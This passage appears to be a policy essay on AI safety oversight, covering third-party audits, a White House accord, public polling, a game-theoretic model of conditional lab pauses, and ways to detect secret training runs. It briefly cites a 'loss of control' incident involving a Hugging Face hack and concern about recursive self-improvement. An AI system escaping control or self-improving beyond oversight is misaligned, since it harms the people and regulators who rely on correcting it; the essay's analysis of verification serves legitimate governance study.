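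In June 2026 Amodei proposed a faster approach, in which qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US aviation regulator can with aircraft.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Financial auditors compare a company's books with established accounting rules, but there are no agreed rules for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI. The first AI auditors would probably have to check whether a company had followed its own safety policy. A company with a vague policy could pass easily, so lawmakers would also have to set minimum requirements for the policy.

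Critics who suspect regulatory capture will worry that audits burden small competitors. To avoid this, the California and New York laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, Lawfare reports, but start-ups dispute that such thresholds fully protect them.

A law's main advantage is that breaking it can cost money. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court can make both sides produce evidence under oath, which no voluntary evaluator can do.

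### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord that includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also contains no rules on how the reviews should work, so a company could satisfy the evaluation measure by having a sympathetic consultant do a brief review.

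The accord may still be useful because it covers more companies than the September pledges did. A reporter can now ask Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to name their evaluators, publish the terms of access and give a date for the first report. If they refuse, the public learns something about how seriously they took the promise.

The accord may also have made retreat easier, because a company that has made both a precise promise and a vague one can choose which to be judged by. OpenAI said its November programme supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

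### What the public asks for

Americans want more than the accord provides. In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. More than half of respondents *strongly* supported disclosure and independent review.

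Some of this support may be shallow. The published answers to the disclosure question include no share for people who were unsure, whereas a third of the same sample had no view on the companies' own proposals when given that option. The summary also mentions no downsides, such as slower releases or higher prices. Only 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagreed with a company about safety. The 80% figure is probably higher because people were imagining a system already found to be risky.

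A poll can't show that a safety check such as an audit works, because respondents have no way to know whether it would find a hidden danger. Nor can a poll show that the check would restore trust. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* concludes that public support depends on companies showing how they manage risk. The 2,012 adults it surveyed ranked preventing harm, deception and manipulation among their top three priorities, but only 16 of the 110 companies it reviewed mention this in their AI disclosures. Just Capital did not ask respondents whether disclosing more about this would change their minds.

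A good evaluator may lower trust by finding problems. NPR reports that METR's study of Anthropic raised concern about recursive self-improvement and prompted calls for new regulation.

### The conditional pause as a game

The marchers want each chief executive to promise a pause if every other major laboratory "credibly" does the same. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show how credible the others would have to be. Take two laboratories that must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better result for the laboratory making the choice:

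| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each laboratory does best if both pause and worst if it pauses alone, so its choice depends on the probability *p* that the other will pause. On average, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

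A leader who thinks the rival is 60% likely to pause should therefore race, since racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4. If the rival's leader thinks the same, both will race even though each would prefer that both pause. Verification can lead both to pause instead. If an inspector's report raises each leader's estimate to 90%, pausing is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9.

Inspection also limits a laboratory's loss if it pauses and its rival does not. A laboratory that quickly discovers its rival is racing can resume work before it falls far behind. If that raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 1.5, a leader would need to see only a little more than a one-third chance of the rival pausing to justify doing the same.

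Extra competitors make a pause harder because any one of them could spoil it by racing. If a leader is 90% sure that each of four rivals will pause, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four pause is only about 66%, just under the two-thirds required.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the whole market. Racing is then always better, since it is worth 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Proof that the rival has paused no longer gives a leader a reason to pause, because the leader still gains by cheating. The promise needs a penalty for cheating, and verification matters because cheating has to be detected before it can be punished.

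For a joint pause to hold, the expected penalty for cheating must be more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught must be more than 2, and if they catch only one in ten, it must be more than 10. An expected penalty of 2 would return the value of racing alone to 3, which restores the first game, and each leader would again need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would pause. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a licence. A rival can also punish a cheat by immediately resuming training, which takes away the lead the cheat hoped to gain.

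The game the laboratories are playing depends partly on how much their leaders fear catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar choice between two countries. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing makes development safe but slower. Both countries pause if their leaders fear losing control much more than losing the race, and both race if the reverse is true. In between, each country will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in the first game above.

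The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. The 15% figure is a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers.

Outsiders can also use the game to test a leader's warnings. An executive who truly expects a race to end in disaster should place little value on winning it, so reliable verification should be nearly enough to make him pause. Amodei could answer that a joint pause is worth less than 4 because it would delay cures for disease. If he valued it at 2.5, he would prefer to race even in the first game.

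### Foreign competitors and hidden training runs

Critics of a pause often argue that China would carry on. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion as it works towards superintelligence. This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a conditional pause would not begin until the Chinese laboratories had credibly joined.

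A country that is behind in AI may have less reason to join a pause. In one version of the model, the leading country wants to pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to catch up. Inspectors could expose the racing but could not make that country want to stop. A joint pause is easier to sustain in the model when winning brings less of an advantage over losing, which suggests that a promise to share the benefits of AI could help as much as a threat.

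A laboratory could also announce a pause and keep training models in secret. Proposals to detect this usually focus on computing power. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a data centre that holds them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Governments could register who owns the chips, and inspectors could compare the register with the equipment in each building. They could also check electricity use and computer logs against the laboratory's account of what it was running. Under some proposals, the chips themselves would keep records.

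Counting chips is much easier than finding out what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and reinforcement learning looks especially similar to ordinary use because the model spends much of its time producing answers. Better methods may also let a laboratory train a dangerous model with fewer chips than the limit inspectors monitor. Roussel and colleagues list the lack of verification tools as a practical obstacle to any agreement, and the laboratory employees who signed the July letter asked for governments to help develop these tools.

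Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap because they can read internal records and ask engineers what a training run is for. METR's team has already examined figures on the computing power Anthropic uses for training. Anthropic's November promise to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks would be a good small test. If METR can see the records, it could report whether the run began early and still reveal nothing about the model.
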